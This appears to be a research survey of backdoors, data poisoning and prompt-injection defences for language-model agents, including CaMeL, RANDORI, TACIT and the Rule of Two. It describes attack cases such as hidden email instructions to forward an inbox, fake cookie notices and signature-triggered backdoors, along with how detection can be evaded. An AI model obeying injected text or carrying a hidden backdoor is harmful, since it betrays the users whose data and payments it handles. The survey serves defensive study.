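Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors. Their first proof concerns a defender who can only query the model. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves exactly as before unless the input contains a valid signature. To find an input that reveals the backdoor, the defender would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

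The second proof covers a defender who can read both the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple models that use random numbers by design. The attacker runs the normal training program on the normal data, but replaces the random numbers with chosen ones that look random. Telling the chosen numbers from random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe no efficient program can solve.

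Both proofs assume that the attacker trains the model or can alter it afterward, which a write-without-read attacker cannot do. The second proof also does not cover today's large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because poisoning leaves statistical traces.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model can learn when to misbehave purely from the labels or responses in an attacker's training examples, a defender can learn the same rule by repeating the training with an equal number of similar examples. An attacker therefore can't plant a rule this way that is too complex for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule was easy to plant and to recover, but both attacker and defender stayed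 at chance with a cryptographically hard one.

Kaneko's proof shows that a defender who has enough examples of inputs that activate a backdoor can work out the rule and block new triggers. But the proof doesn't provide a way to find the first example, and finding such examples is the original problem.

### What imperfect detection is worth

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes testing defences by having one team poison a model and another try to detect the poisoning. Forethought is most concerned about a future model that is secretly loyal to one person, and the likely attackers in that scenario are insiders and state hackers more than people who post comments.

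Forethought outlines three situations. In Plan A, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from secretly replacing it. In Plan B, the company does the last two but lacks the record. In Plan C, it only audits the model, so better detection can't help if someone swaps the model afterwards. Forethought suspects that leading companies are in Plan C. It would put about 55 per cent of new research effort into Plan B, 40 per cent into Plan A and 5 per cent into Plan C.

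Several proposals address backdoors whose trigger the defender doesn't know. For example, a developer could plant ten triggers of its own, train the model to ignore them, and test whether the model also stops responding to the attacker's. There is some early support for removing such backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised training method that made removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger, though only under the conditions its developers tested.

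An imperfect detector can still force an attacker to plant more poisoned documents. If a filter removes 90 per cent of them, an attacker who needs 250 in the training set must get 2,500 to the filter. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues estimated, that would raise the number of comments from about 6,300 to 63,000, which would be easier to notice. But a filter that caught only 5.8 per cent, the best result against Phantom Transfer, would raise the number of documents needed from 250 to about 265.

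Avoiding detection can also weaken the attack. Haselhorst and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep their internal activity close to a clean model's, and could not hide the backdoor without making it less effective. Their simulated attacker controlled the whole training process. Someone who can only add documents can't directly adjust the model's internal activity, or check whether a private detector would catch the result. Forethought therefore suggests that companies restrict access to the details of their filters and audits, so attackers can't practise against them.

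## What limits the damage when hostile data gets in?

Since no filter or detector catches all hostile text, designers also try to limit what an agent can do after reading some. The basic principle is that low-trust data should not determine high-trust actions. David C reports a simple version from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. Biba's low-water mark policy applied much the same idea to programs. But an email assistant that lost its tools whenever it opened an email would be of little use. Designers can keep an agent more useful by tracking trust separately for each piece of data.

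### Labels that follow data

A label is a tag that ordinary software attaches to a piece of data and that the model can't change. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two kinds. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. If a program makes new data z from x and y, then:

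- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted;
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), the people who may read both.

Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another. Only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both documents. If either document is untrusted because a stranger wrote it, the summary is untrusted too.

Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a rule. A rule for payments might require that only trusted data influenced the decision to pay and the choice of account. A rule for email might let the agent send data only to people listed as permitted readers of that data.

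Language models make this awkward, because nobody can tell which parts of the context influenced a particular word. To be safe, the software has to assume that all of them did. So a single untrusted email makes everything the model writes afterward untrusted, and the rules soon block most useful actions.

### One email through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, gets around this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, the plan looks like this:

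```
message = read_latest_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

CaMeL handles the task as follows:

1. A trusted planning model receives the user's request, but not the email, and writes the plan.
2. A program called an interpreter runs the first line. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. On the second line, the interpreter gives the email to another model, the reader. The reader has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an email address.
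4. The interpreter labels the address untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before running the third line, the interpreter checks the rule for sending email. If the user already trusts this address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The planning model never receives that instruction, and its plan has no step that forwards anything. The model that reads the email might follow the instruction, but it can't forward anything because it has no tools.

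The attacker can still get the reader to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The label, rather than the separation of the models, prevents anything from being sent there automatically, because the interpreter asks before sending to an unfamiliar address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms the difference with a formal model. In its example, an agent with two separate models but no labels leaked private notes in a reply, while the same agent with labels never sent them.

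### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings, where some of the data the agent reads contains attackers' instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL on the full benchmark, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks without an attack. SecureClaw, a rival defence that lets the agent choose its actions one at a time, completed 59.

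Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much of this penalty comes from the label rules. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with the rules on and off, and compared it with their own system, RANDORI. The table gives their results with GPT-5.2, using three runs per task. The totals differ because some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
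|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, label rules off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, label rules on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| RANDORI, label rules on | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |

Keeping the planning model away from untrusted text stopped all but one attack by itself. The label rules stopped that one too, but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The benchmark understates the value of the labels, because about two-thirds of its combinations of task and attack need a tool that the user's task would never call, and a fixed plan blocks those automatically. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would focus on changing a value, such as an account number, in a step the plan already contains, and only the labels protect against that.

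Even without label rules, a fixed plan lowers task completion. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks with its label rules off. Completion averaged 21.6 percentage points lower than with undefended agents across five models, and 13.4 points lower for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a search returns something unexpected, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its plan. CaMeL also requires the form of each tool's results to be known in advance.

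Strict rules make some requests impossible. If a user says "do the jobs listed in this email", the email's contents must determine the actions, which the rules forbid. CaMeL's users also have to write and maintain the rules, and Kolluri and colleagues note that such defences use more tokens than trained resistance or detectors do.

### A successor that can make exceptions

RANDORI performed best in this comparison. It recovers some of the lost tasks through endorsement, a step in the plan that deliberately relabels a piece of untrusted data as trusted. The planning model must choose any endorsements before it sees outside data. RANDORI also tests its plan in an artificial environment first, so it can fix programming errors without exposing the planning model to real tool results.

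Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both runs used the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, RANDORI would have blocked the attack, but it could not have done the user's task either. The labels can show that the payment details came from a file, but not whether the file's contents can be trusted.

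RANDORI's advantage over CaMeL is less certain than it looks in the table, because the test used only 16 different tasks and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two systems' completion rates overlap. The evidence for RANDORI's security is stronger. Garby and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that, in plans without endorsement, untrusted data can't affect the trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

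They also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program sets a variable called `rich` to "yes", then changes it to "no" if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL adds the secret label to `rich` only when the program makes that change. If the balance is not low, the program skips the change and `rich` stays public, even though its value reveals that the balance is not low.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which checks an agent's programs for leaks before running them. The agent writes the programs in Scala, and the compiler rejects any that could send private data somewhere it shouldn't go. In simulated airline and retail customer service, three models completed slightly more tasks with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Garby and colleagues report that TACIT stopped all but one of 1,926 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. That is a broader test than RANDORI's,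 though the two systems faced different tasks and models.

### What a fixed plan leaves exposed

An attacker can mislead a user with a false summary without triggering any forbidden action. If a user asks CaMeL to summarise an email containing an attacker's text, the reader model has to process that text, which may cause it to report that a meeting has moved or that an invoice is genuine. The interpreter can label the summary untrusted but can't check whether it is accurate, so the user may act on false information.

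False information can also influence which of the steps allowed by its plan an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. Their plans include routine branches, such as dismissing a cookie notice if one appears. If an attacker puts a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent can click it and land on the attacker's website, even though the attacker has added no step to the plan. Label rules help less here because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. The adapted agent also kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading undefended models.

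Protection can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The database of applications contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent pasted the resulting summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and so planned an extra email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

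The remedy is to give each agent two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for data that never reaches its planning model. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks on five models succeeded in an average of 12.9 per cent of cases with no defence, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the two inputs. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger ones might.

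CaMeL's design also assumes that the planning model is trustworthy. A file path in the user's own request could activate the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining data, and the planning model might then write the malicious command into the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL with a program that checks a whole plan before any tool runs. But it labels any fixed value that the planning model writes into the plan as trusted, so a rule about labels would miss this command, although a rule against running downloaded scripts would catch it.

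### Fewer permissions and more questions

A simpler limit, which doesn't require rebuilding the agent, is to remove tools it doesn't need. Cline's automated system needed only to sort problem reports. If it had not also been able to run commands, an attack through a hostile report would have failed at its first step, though the report could still have caused the model to mark it as urgent.

A sandbox, which restricts the files and internet addresses a program can reach, limits permissions in a similar way. It can stop an agent from deleting files outside its project. But *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* points out that a sandbox that lets an agent read a private file and contact an outside service won't stop it from sending the file to that service.

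An agent can also ask its user to approve any consequential action. This would stop an injected instruction to pay an unfamiliar account if the user read the request carefully. It fails if the user approves out of habit or if the attacker's account name looks like a supplier's. People who see many such requests tend to stop reading them, so asking less often can make each request more useful.

Labels can help an agent decide when to ask a person for approval. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an agent that plans its actions around the label rules. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without asking, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES, the earlier system it builds on. An agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent without asking.

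PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. However, this also approves any hostile line the user overlooks.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two gives designers a way to choose which powers to remove. Until models can reliably recognise and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

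- A: it processes untrusted input;
- B: it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. For example, an email assistant might receive spam containing an instruction to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The designer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only emails from trusted senders (removing A), keeping it away from the real inbox (removing B), or requiring approval for each message it sends (removing C).

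The rule is easier to apply than data labels, but it treats everything in a session alike. Meta acknowledges that an assistant with A and B can still give its user a false answer. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent's memory keeps the hostile text.

### Checks before saving to memory

Dash and colleagues argue that agents should check information just before saving it, because a plausible false statement looks harmless when it arrives. They found no such check between an agent's deciding to save something and saving it.

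One way to limit the damage is to restrict what each source may add. If only the user's messages can create preferences, a recipe page can't make the agent remember that the user loves lemons. The agent could also record the source of each entry and ignore entries from strangers when making later decisions. It would need to keep those records when it summarizes a long session, or it could lose track of which claims came from strangers.

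Another check compares an entry with what the agent is allowed to do. In one of Dash and colleagues' examples, a document says that staff must re-enter their Wi-Fi password at an outside website. A program could reject this because the address isn't on an approved list, without checking whether the statement is true. This kind of check wouldn't catch a false closing time for the local market.

Dash and colleagues did not test these proposals. The closest evidence comes from their two agents. OpenClaw, which was more cautious about saving, stored far fewer planted false facts than HERMES. But the agents differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adding a check.

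### Hashes, signatures and records for training data

Training can't preserve labels on individual documents, because every document affects the same weights. Developers therefore have to control what enters the training set and keep records that help them trace a problem later.

The cryptographic hashes that some image datasets now publish can reveal later changes, because nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. Suppose a dataset's compilers find an image x on a website and publish its hash, h = H(x). A developer who later downloads a file y from the same address accepts it only if

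H(y) = h

This check catches a replaced image. But if the image was already hostile when the compilers recorded it, y = x and the check succeeds, because the hash shows only that the file hasn't changed. Likewise, 250 poisoned documents that were in a dataset from the beginning would pass every later hash check.

Delayed snapshots give people time to notice hostile material before it is recorded. Wikipedia's copies, for example, could include only edits that had stood for a set period. Based on the correction times Carlini and colleagues measured, a one-hour delay would keep out roughly two-thirds of the bad edits that volunteers eventually correct. A longer delay would keep out more but make the copy less current. Even a long delay would not keep out a false claim that nobody notices.

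A publisher can also sign its pages digitally, using a secret key to produce a code that anyone can verify. Someone who buys the publisher's expired web address doesn't get the key, so they can't sign new pages as the publisher. But a recipe site would probably sign the whole page, including the stranger's comment. A propaganda network can also sign its articles, since a signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show whether it is honest.

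A provenance record shows where each document came from, when the developer collected it and who could have changed it. The developer could then limit the amount of text from pages that strangers can edit, or remove everything from a source that turned out to be hostile. If a model had already trained on that material, the developer would still have to pay for retraining or accept the weaknesses of unlearning.

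An accurate record of where data came from can still mislead if the content was copied from somewhere else. When a Wikipedia article repeats a claim from the Pravda network, a simple record lists Wikipedia as the source. A developer who removed all of Pravda's own pages would leave the claim in the data.

### Trained judgement or enforced limits

Some developers expect training to make models resistant enough for many uses, while others want software to keep untrusted data separate without relying on the model's judgement. A trained model can read an email, change its plan and carry out a list of jobs, but its developer has to accept that some attacks will succeed. Enforced separation can rule out whole kinds of attack, but it leaves some tasks unfinished, requires someone to maintain the rules and interrupts the user with questions.

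Supporters of enforcement argue that a very low average failure rate is not enough, because attackers look for the cases that fail. Willison writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". Kolluri and colleagues make the same argument against relying on trained resistance or detectors in critical systems.

*The Devil is in the Context* tested several defences on newly generated attacks, which succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time against an undefended agent. CaMeL cut this to 2.5 per cent but completed only 27.5 per cent of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to detect injections, let 7.5 per cent of attacks succeed and completed 90 per cent of tasks. Many users would prefer PromptArmor for work where a mistake would do little harm, although an attacker who could study the detector might succeed more often.

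A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on the stakes. Let q be the share of tasks that contain an attack, p the chance that an attack succeeds against the trained model, and u the share of tasks lost to enforcement. If enforcement stops every attack, it is worth using when

q × p × (cost of a successful attack) > u × (value of a completed task)

Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack, and attacks succeed 0.21 per cent of the time, which was GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's own test. If enforcement loses 13.4 per cent of tasks, as it did for the two strongest models in the maintenance test, it is worthwhile only if a successful attack does about 64,000 times as much damage as a completed task is worth. An attack on a company's payment system might do that much damage, but few attacks on a recipe assistant would. The required ratio falls quickly if attackers target the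 system or find an attack that works more often, and neither rate stays fixed once there is money to steal.

Developers combine the two approaches. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Google trains Chrome's agent on known attacks and has a second model approve or veto each action. The second model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so hostile text on the page can't reach it directly. Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task and is designed to ask the user before a purchase.

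OpenAI has invested heavily in training models to resist injection, but it also recommends limits outside the model. Its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that they must check whom an agent is acting for and whether its task stays within permitted bounds, since a valid credential doesn't settle which actions the agent may take.
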